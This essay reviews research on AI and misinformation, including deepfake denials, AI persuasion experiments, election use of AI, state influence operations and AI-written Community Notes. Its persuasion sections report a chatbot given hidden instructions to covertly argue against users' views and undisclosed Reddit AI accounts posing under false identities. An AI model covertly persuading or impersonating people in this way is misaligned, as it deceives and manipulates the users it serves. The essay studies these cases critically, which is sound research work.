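Misplaced distrust can protect a liar. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gets by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The denial becomes more plausible as people come to believe that fakes are more common.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem in probability. Let π be the share of recordings that are fake, *s* the chance that a detector flags a fake, and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a genuine recording. By Bayes' rule, a recording that passes the detector is genuine with probability

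(1 − π)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − π)(1 − *f*) + π(1 − *s*)].

The liar's dividend is the chance that a recording is fake even though it passed a detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 10% of recordings are fake, one that passes has a 2.3% chance of being fake, and a politician who denies it deserves little belief. If voters think that half of all recordings are fake, they will put that chance at about 17%. So people who exaggerate how common fakes are help liars, even if they mean to protect voters.

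Cameras and newsrooms can attach a cryptographic signature that a forger can't copy. This eliminates the dividend on signed recordings but raises it on unsigned ones. If 90% of the genuine recordings in the example are signed, fakes make up a larger share of the unsigned recordings, and an unsigned recording that passes the detector has a 19% chance of being fake. A waiter who uses an old phone that can't sign recordings to film a minister taking a bribe would then face more doubt than before.

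In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how well such denials work, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician's scandal. Some groups were then given an invented statement in which the politician called the report misinformation. When the report was written, the false denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations. In one experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In another, the share who believed the politician had made the offensive remark fell from 44% to about 35%, although earlier versions of that question had shown no clear change.

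Denials that mentioned misinformation failed against video in three of four tests. They did better than an apology and at least as well as a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. So part of the dividend is probably the ordinary benefit politicians get from denying things, which predates deepfakes.

The video tests date from 2021 and 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran a newer one in early 2024 with 182 people, mostly German students. Participants watched genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech, then read either a false claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. But the apology was for being drunk at work, and that admission may have lowered the second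 group's ratings. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap.

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tweeted that a recording of him was AI-made, but investigators later showed that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that people trusted this tweet less than one containing an actual deepfake, and suggests that their view of the politician may have influenced their judgement. A false denial may therefore do little to help a politician who already has a bad reputation.

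### Is it rational to trust nothing?

Ferrara expects a broader loss of trust, in which people may rationally discount all digital evidence because faking it is now so much easier than checking it. Ferrara calls the resulting delays and checks an "epistemic tax" and warns that verification could become available only to those who can afford it.

People seem to be bad at recognising fakes by looking at them. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,438 judgements of news texts from 504 people. Participants identified AI-written text only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. People more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious but hardly more accurate. Accuracy in spotting false news also fell from 71% in a person's first ten judgements to 61% in the twenty-first to thirtieth, although this exploratory analysis didn't account for some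 people dropping out. The texts came from models no newer than GPT-4o, so text from current models is probably harder to spot.

The ease of making fakes is a poor guide to how many reach a reader, so it isn't enough reason for people to stop believing what they see. Let *p* be the share of claims reaching a reader that are false, *b* the benefit of accepting a true one and *h* the harm of accepting a false one. If she can't tell them apart, accepting a claim is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *ph*. If 5% of claims are false, she should accept one unless a false claim does more than 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. If 25% are false, the limit falls to three times. Easier forgery therefore makes trust irrational only if it greatly raises *p* or if accepting a false claim does great harm.

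Trusting the wrong source is sometimes very costly. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums on instructions from what looked like senior colleagues in a fabricated video meeting. The sensible response to such instructions is to call a colleague on a known number before sending the money, which takes a few minutes.

That response also shows why distrust of recordings needn't lead people to distrust everyone. Ferrara recommends trusting what comes through a process people can audit, rather than what looks authentic. A parent can't tell whether a leaflet on her phone is genuine, but she can open the agency's own website. One newspaper can check a document for a million readers, and it loses readers if it gets too many wrong. AI can imitate the newspaper's style far more easily than it can take over its web address.

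Experiments haven't found a general collapse in trust either. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a false denial reduced trust in the media. But a single denial is a weak test of a process that might take years, and only 23% to 33% of the comparison groups in Schiff and colleagues' experiments trusted the media, so trust had less room to fall. The high initial trust in AI advisers is stronger evidence against the idea that the public discounts everything on a screen.

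Ferrara's predictions include heavier reliance on authenticated channels, slower corrections and more strategic denials. Testing them could settle more of this question. If people do move to authenticated channels, the agency should benefit, as long as parents regard it as one. Honest but unfamiliar sources, such as a small, little-known patients' group, are most likely to lose out.

### Warnings and AI labels

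Defenders can cause some of the general scepticism. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites experiments by Hameleers and by Van der Meer and colleagues in which labelling a text as misinformation also reduced trust in unrelated information. Grohmann and colleagues cite similar evidence that awareness of the threat can make accurate information less credible. These effects correspond to the campaign that moves acceptance from 60% and 30% to 50% and 20%. A warning about a particular claim or trick is less likely to have this effect than a warning that anything might be false.

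Labeling text as AI-written is a milder case. Wang and colleagues showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy. It had no measurable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in general. Explaining generative AI to people beforehand reduced the loss of perceived accuracy.

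The label may matter even less to persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which policy messages shifted the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points. Labels attributing the messages to AI or to a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. An agency that admits to using AI would therefore lose little persuasive force, but a label on a false AI-made post would also do very little to protect readers.

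The wording and timing of AI disclosures also affect trust. People find messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. In *Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment on health messages, people who knew from the start that AI had written the message learned less from it, but thought better of its source, than people who found out afterwards. The agency would probably do best to disclose from the start anyway, because its opponents would be eager to reveal any use of AI it hid.

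### Wary rather than gullible

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Acerbi's co-authors, thinks the main harm comes from people accepting too little new information, rather than from gullibility. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, he argues that people reject messages that don't fit their existing views unless they have good reason to trust the source, clear signs of expertise or sound arguments. Most people with false beliefs about vaccines or elections have seen the correct information at least once and rejected it.

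Mercier gives the example of France, where about 80% of people were hesitant when COVID-19 vaccination began. About 80% later supported it, after seeing that vaccinated people around them were fine. Jones and colleagues found this kind of feedback to be necessary, and in France it came within months. People can't see as quickly that the HPV vaccine prevents cancer.

If Mercier is right, an AI-written post from an account the parent has never heard of will have little effect on her, whether it is accurate or false. Creating ten thousand new accounts to post accurate information would be mostly wasted effort. The agency would have the advantage among parents who already trust it. It would struggle to reach the others, because AI can write messages quickly but can't give their sender a reputation.

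Part of the experiment fits Mercier's account well, although the students who followed an unknown adviser look like a counterexample. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint from the AI that named an answer without giving reasons. In the last round 17% of them gave in, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. People were fairly wary of a bare assertion from a stranger and much less wary of an argument. Content from an unfamiliar source, whether accurate or false, should therefore persuade the parent more as an explanation she can question than as another post in her feed.

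Wariness also fails when people are wrong about who is speaking. Mercier once gave 20 euros to a well-dressed stranger who claimed to be a doctor who didn't have his wallet. He later reasoned that the loan would have been sensible if the man had been a doctor. The invented mothers work the same way, because a parent who is suspicious of strangers and officials may still listen to another parent. The agency's best honest response is to use a messenger the parent already knows, such as a family doctor or school nurse.

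## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

The fifth premise is that messages also persuade people who aren't paid to read them. In most experiments so far, researchers paid participants for their attention, whereas a school nurse has a parent's attention because the parent came to see her.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive experimental results, based on 18,978 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

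The human persuaders were experienced and had incentives to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion |
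|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They could see which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

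The AI only tied with the coached debaters when it was held to roughly their pace. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage without limits seems to come from the number of facts it can fit in, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under the limits. That advantage probably shrinks wherever people won't read 300 words at a time, which includes most of social media.

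The fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to give money to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be poor evidence about real donations. The canvassers also had to type, which suits an AI better than someone used to talking to people.

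Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it. A lasting effect probably requires more than one conversation.

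### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

People normally open a chatbot to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet, not to hear a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot can do under those conditions. They built one with the usual features, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

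- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
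- **One open conversation (632 people).** People used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation about basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or AI. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

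Even so, basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics on everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations in the direction it argued, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively. The 1-point effect could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

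Rarity explains only part of the difference. About half of the covert group heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once, so rarity accounts for a factor of about two. Velez and colleagues estimate that these people's views moved by 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the weakness of the messages accounts for a further factor of about five. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. People may also have forgotten what they heard. Among those with whom the chatbot had an opening to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, although these people were not a random sample.

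An open campaign can match the covert one while reaching far fewer people. If it moves everyone who has a conversation by 0.36 standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else, it needs to reach at least about 9% of the population (0.034/0.36) to equal the covert campaign's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations.

This comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. They cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 after ten months.

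A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, though they didn't use it less during the experiment. People rated the open chatbot more than a standard deviation higher than a neutral one for both bias and trying to persuade.

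The usual pool of survey participants may also be unusually easy to persuade. Before the field experiment, the same researchers had two models hold open conversations about basic income with people recruited from a paid survey site. The models moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 among the voters, though the conversations may have differed in other ways.

Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant moment in the conversation before making its case. The invented mothers' posts appear in a parent's feed whether or not she has raised the subject, but short posts persuade less than conversations do.

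### AI in the 2026 midterms

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that campaigns have not gained votes by using AI, although such gains would be expected if AI can beat champion debaters. Its main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026.

Campaigns used AI. In early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, and just under $80 million spent on them. By October, the project's totals had risen to 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

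Tadepalli puts the final total at at least $187 million and attributes about 90% of it to Republicans. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is a weak test because the polls already include anyone the ads persuaded beforehand, and a four-point polling error could hide a one-point gain. The ads also provide little evidence about the kind of AI persuasion that did well in experiments. An AI-made video of a candidate hugging Hillary Clinton is still an ordinary attack ad, and without AI the campaign would probably have spent the money on another one. At most, the result is evidence against a large late swing.

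Text-message chatbots more closely resemble the experiments. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) describes their growing use and warns that the chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

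If the 1.7% of targeted voters who replied had moved 21 points, as far as people did in Velez and colleagues' open conversations, support among all targeted voters would have risen by about 0.4 points. If only those who stayed for an hour had moved that far, support would have risen by between 0.04 and 0.07 points. To match the covert chatbot, the campaign needed replies from one in eleven targeted voters, about five times as many as it got. People's choice of candidate is also probably harder to change than their opinion on basic income.

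One campaign's reply rate is weak evidence, and no published experiment has measured how many votes these chatbots won. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held just before the vote, still lists the technology's effectiveness among the fundamental open questions.

### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns and can continue for years. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used its models, and it rates the impact of these operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explains that a 1 means the campaign stayed within a single community or platform, while a 6 means it led to a policy response or other concrete action such as violence. None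 of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2.

Many later operations also attracted few people. OpenAI (2025) found that the main X account of an operation called "Newstop Africa" had 172 followers and that none of its posts got more than four retweets. In June 2026 CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for campaigns that used fake American accounts to join the debate over data centres.

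Tadepalli relies on the first report to argue that AI-assisted operations are ineffective. That evidence was out of date by the time the essay appeared in November. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* had described a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation a 5, its highest rating yet for an operation it had disrupted.

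NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operatives who said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a leader of the struggle for independence, but his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A local outlet confirmed that one of the school events took place. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. NPR also reports that the operatives took credit for events they hadn't caused.

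This success is hard to attribute to AI's ability to argue persuasively. The schools seem to have complied because they thought the request came from their education authority, and someone could have forged such a request without a language model. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

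AI helped the Iranian operation more. Posing as seven invented journalists, its operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, but hardly anyone responded.

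OpenAI found that stories planted in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. A propagandist who persuades a dozen editors reaches their readers without having to attract each reader individually. But not all of an outlet's followers read every article, and nobody measured whether those who read the planted stories changed their minds.

### What this evidence could miss

OpenAI can find only the operations that use its models, and the Russian operatives made themselves easier to find by describing their work to ChatGPT. More careful operatives could run an open model on their own computers and leave no such record. Careless operations are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases. But a covert campaign that moved national opinion by five or ten points would be hard to miss, even if nobody knew who was behind it.

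In one clear example, covert AI persuasion also worked on people who weren't taking part in a paid survey. Researchers from Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, without telling its users. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users did, according to Linch. Some used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but also more realistic for that reason, since real manipulators will lie too. However, people post on this forum to invite others to change their minds, so the AI still had willing listeners.

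Small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues point out. Suppose a candidate is ahead by 502,000 votes to 498,000. Just over 2,000 of the leader's voters would have to switch to change the result. If a covert chatbot persuades 1% of the people it argues against, it would have to reach about 200,000 of the leader's voters, or two in five. A minor chatbot couldn't reach that many, but one of the most popular ones might.

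The average effect of a mass campaign is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do by using AI to persuade one member of a small group. If a school board were set to reject a vaccination clinic by four votes to three, an attacker who wanted that result would only need to keep one wavering member from switching, which would be worth weeks of research and private messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

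Finally, models are changing quickly. Most participants in the eight-week experiment never used the stronger of its two models, and the weaker one ran with reasoning switched off. Better models will probably persuade people more once a conversation starts, but that won't affect the 98% of voters who never reply. A bigger change would come from models that are better at getting people to reply, or from people talking to AI about more parts of their lives.

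Linch estimates that current AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion overall. Linch counts winning attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and on that definition the estimate is reasonable, even though it seems low for a system that beats champion debaters. AI is already an expert at persuading people during a conversation, but it is still fairly poor at getting them to have one.

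### Who has willing listeners?

Debunkers also struggle to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. Costello and colleagues' chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, but only among people who had agreed to talk to it. If the agency texted every parent and 1.7% replied, an effect of that size would lower average belief in the infertility claim by about 0.2 points. To undo a one-point rise, the agency's chatbot would have to talk with about one parent in twelve.

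Getting people to chat with an AI outside an experiment could be hard. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, offering to pay them to join a three-month study, and fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) enrolled. Joining the study is a bigger commitment than a ten-minute chat, but people can ignore an email from a health agency just as easily.

Someone who wants to lower the vaccination rate can also try to persuade any parent who will listen. The government agency has to find the parents who already believe the claim, and they are probably the least likely to accept its invitation.

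A manipulator can also reach an audience that somebody else has built, as the Iranian operators did with invented journalists, and AI search tools offer another way to do this. In October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Someone who asks an AI tool about a candidate is already willing to listen to the answer. Political groups have noticed this, and Xinhua describes a new industry that advises candidates on how to influence the answers AI tools give voters about them.

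The agency doesn't need to hide what it is doing, so it can use the open kind of conversation, which had about ten times the effect. The family doctors and nurses who speak for it may also be as persuasive as AI. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that AI may not have the same advantage over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

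Whether accurate information or manipulation reaches people more easily therefore depends on the subject. Parents usually have to agree to an HPV vaccination, so the agency knows roughly when they will decide and can make sure someone is there to answer questions. The fake video of Talarico appeared the day after early voting began in Texas. Voters had no scheduled conversation with anyone who could tell them it was false, and an AI tool repeated the video's claims to some of those who looked for an answer.

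## What corrections achieve, alone and at scale

Debunking corrects a false claim after people have encountered it, while prebunking warns them beforehand. AI can write either kind of correction in seconds. How much good that does depends on how much a correction changes readers' minds and how many people read it in time.

### What a correction does to one reader

People often keep relying on a false claim after reading and accepting a correction, which psychologists call continued influence. Suppose a parent reads that a girl collapsed at a local school after her HPV injection, and learns the next day that the girl had skipped breakfast and fainted before the nurse reached her. The parent agrees that the vaccine wasn't to blame, but when she gets a letter offering the vaccine to her own daughter, she still feels uneasy and puts off replying. A researcher who asked her only whether the vaccine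 caused the collapse would count the correction as a complete success.

AI debunking in its current form began with experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was the same size two months later. A chatbot can ask people which evidence they find convincing instead of guessing, as the writer of a leaflet must.

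In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could reduce belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Before the 2024 election, 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims took part in two experiments. In one version, the AI tailored its information to the person's own claim, and in another it tailored its arguments to the person's values. The two versions worked about equally well, and both reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. So participants were responding to the arguments, not just to being told that somebody disagreed.

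The participants who denied the 2020 result most firmly changed their minds the most. They also had the most room to change, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when researchers repeat a question. Even so, the result suggests that the agency's chatbot could persuade a parent who is 95% sure of the infertility claim, if she is willing to talk to it.

Warning people about a source is much easier than answering its claims, but it seems to achieve less. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, on the effects of a misleading AI-generated article. The article influenced participants' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. A warning beforehand lowered participants' general trust in AI-generated information but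 didn't measurably reduce the article's influence. A short platform-style disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading didn't help either.

Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, but fully offsetting it took both the warning and the debunking. The warning would probably also somewhat reduce trust in the agency's own AI-written replies.

Prebunking has worked better when it addresses the claim itself. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology before the 2024 election. They assigned each of 4,293 registered voters one of five rumours about topics such as voting machines and hacking. Some voters read a short AI-written article that combined a weakened version of the rumour with accurate information about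 it, while others read about the effects of remote work on city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting their assigned rumour, adapted from one on the right-wing site Breitbart.

Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale without the prebunking article and fell slightly with it. On average, the accurate article fully offset the false one, at least on the same day. A week later the benefit was smaller but still detectable.

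AI made this quick. Once experts had refined the instructions, the model's articles worked as well without further human review as with it. The agency could therefore prepare an article for each of the few dozen families of claims about its vaccine. But the researchers knew which rumour each voter was about to read and showed them the prebunking article first. The five rumours were also familiar enough that an election office could have guessed them, unlike an invented story about a girl at a particular school.

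A meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers who assess evidence on online information, supports prebunking more broadly. It pooled 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, giving people corrective information before exposure was the most consistent defence against AI-generated misinformation. It produced small to moderate reductions in how accurate people thought the misinformation was. Labels had modest effects on average, but the effects varied widely.

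In Spearing and colleagues' study, the early warning failed and the later correction worked. That result probably differs from this one because of the content of the messages more than their timing. The election articles gave people facts about a particular claim, while the warning only told them to distrust a type of source. The pooled result may also partly reflect general scepticism.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

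In these experiments the researchers put the correction in front of every reader. X's Community Notes comes closer to doing this in ordinary life than most systems. A note goes through four steps:

1. **Writing.** A contributor proposes a short note on a post, usually with a link to a source. At this stage only other contributors can see it.
2. **Rating.** Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
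3. **Scoring.** An algorithm estimates how helpful raters find the note after allowing for their viewpoints.
4. **Display.** If the score reaches 0.40 and the note passes some further checks, X shows it under the post to everyone. The decision can still change until two weeks after the note's creation, when X locks it.

The scoring step is what makes the system unusual. As Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*, the algorithm predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

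*μ* + *i_u* + *i_n* + *f_u* × *f_n*.

Here *μ* is the overall average rating and *i_u* is how generous the rater usually is. The algorithm estimates the rater's viewpoint, *f_u*, and the note's, *f_n*, from past patterns of agreement. When the two have the same sign, their product is positive, so the algorithm predicts a higher rating because of the shared viewpoint. The note's score is the remaining term, *i_n*, which measures how helpful raters find the note whatever their viewpoint.

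Suppose a typical rating is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Two notes on the infertility claim each get 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful".

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Helpful overall | Score before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.3 |

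Both sides give note A an average rating of 0.8, which is 0.5 above the typical rating, so its score is 0.5. Note B averages 1.0 on one side and 0.2 on the other. These are 0.7 above and 0.1 below the typical rating, so its score is the midpoint, 0.3. Each side differs from that midpoint by 0.4, which is attributed to the note's viewpoint. A majority vote would treat the notes alike, but only note A scores above 0.40.

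X still wouldn't show note A. The algorithm pulls every score towards zero, as if each note had about nine extra ratings that found it no more helpful than usual. With *k* real ratings, this multiplies the score by *k*/(*k* + 9), so note A's 0.5 becomes 0.34. The note would need 36 equally favourable ratings to reach 0.40. The adjustment makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but a good note can stay hidden because too few people have rated it.

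Oddly, the adjustment means that a helpful rating can disqualify a note. Suppose note A has its 36 ratings and a generous contributor, whose usual rating is 0.7, also marks it helpful. That is only 0.3 above her usual rating, which is below the 0.40 the note needs on average, so its score falls to 0.398 and it no longer qualifies. In late 2025 X added another scoring model that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings, but still only about one in ten proposed notes appears under a post.

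### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, AI writers run by outside developers have been proposing notes alongside people, though people still do all the rating. X offers the AI writers posts on which users have requested a note, either through a button or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these writers for three months from November 2025. One model searched the web and X for evidence. Another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. It declined for about a third of posts. The writer published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, on 1,597 posts. They compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. They grouped the contributors by the viewpoint the algorithm had inferred, which in practice closely matches political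 leaning.

| Raters | Average share of ratings that were "helpful", AI notes | Average share of ratings that were "helpful", human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

Despite these ratings, X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write a note as soon as they saw a post. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical AI note therefore got fewer ratings, 22 compared with 51 for the typical human note. Under the formula above, a note with 22 ratings needs an unadjusted score of 0.56 to be shown, while one with 51 needs 0.47.

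When Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the difference almost disappeared. X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. Only 190 AI notes had such a match, so a modest gap in either direction is still possible.

The AI's advantage in quality is probably smaller than the table suggests. When the same contributor rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. That is a slight advantage over human volunteers, who are not professional fact-checkers. The advantage was largest on posts about health, medicine and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, which is encouraging for the vaccine agency. AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

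The AI writer was worse at identifying posts that didn't need a note. Contributors ticked "note not needed" in 37% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. For the AI notes, this was often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the Washington think tank R Street, describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, even though the post was a joke.

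R Street's figures show that across the whole platform from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. These figures need not contradict Li and Bakker's, because the AI and human notes come from different pools of posts. People can write about any post, including obscure ones and the cryptocurrency scams that take up much of their effort, while AI writers choose from posts for which users have already requested a note. Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts is a better test of who writes better notes, and R Street's figures measure how the whole system performs.

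### More notes, from fewer writers

The people who run Community Notes make the largest claims for AI notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an AI writer built at SpaceXAI, where all six authors work on Community Notes. The paper reports that X was showing 86% more new notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived a year earlier. The comparison has no control group, so other changes during the year could have contributed to the increase.

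In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters found helpful enough to show, while using 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many successful notes per rating as everyone else combined.

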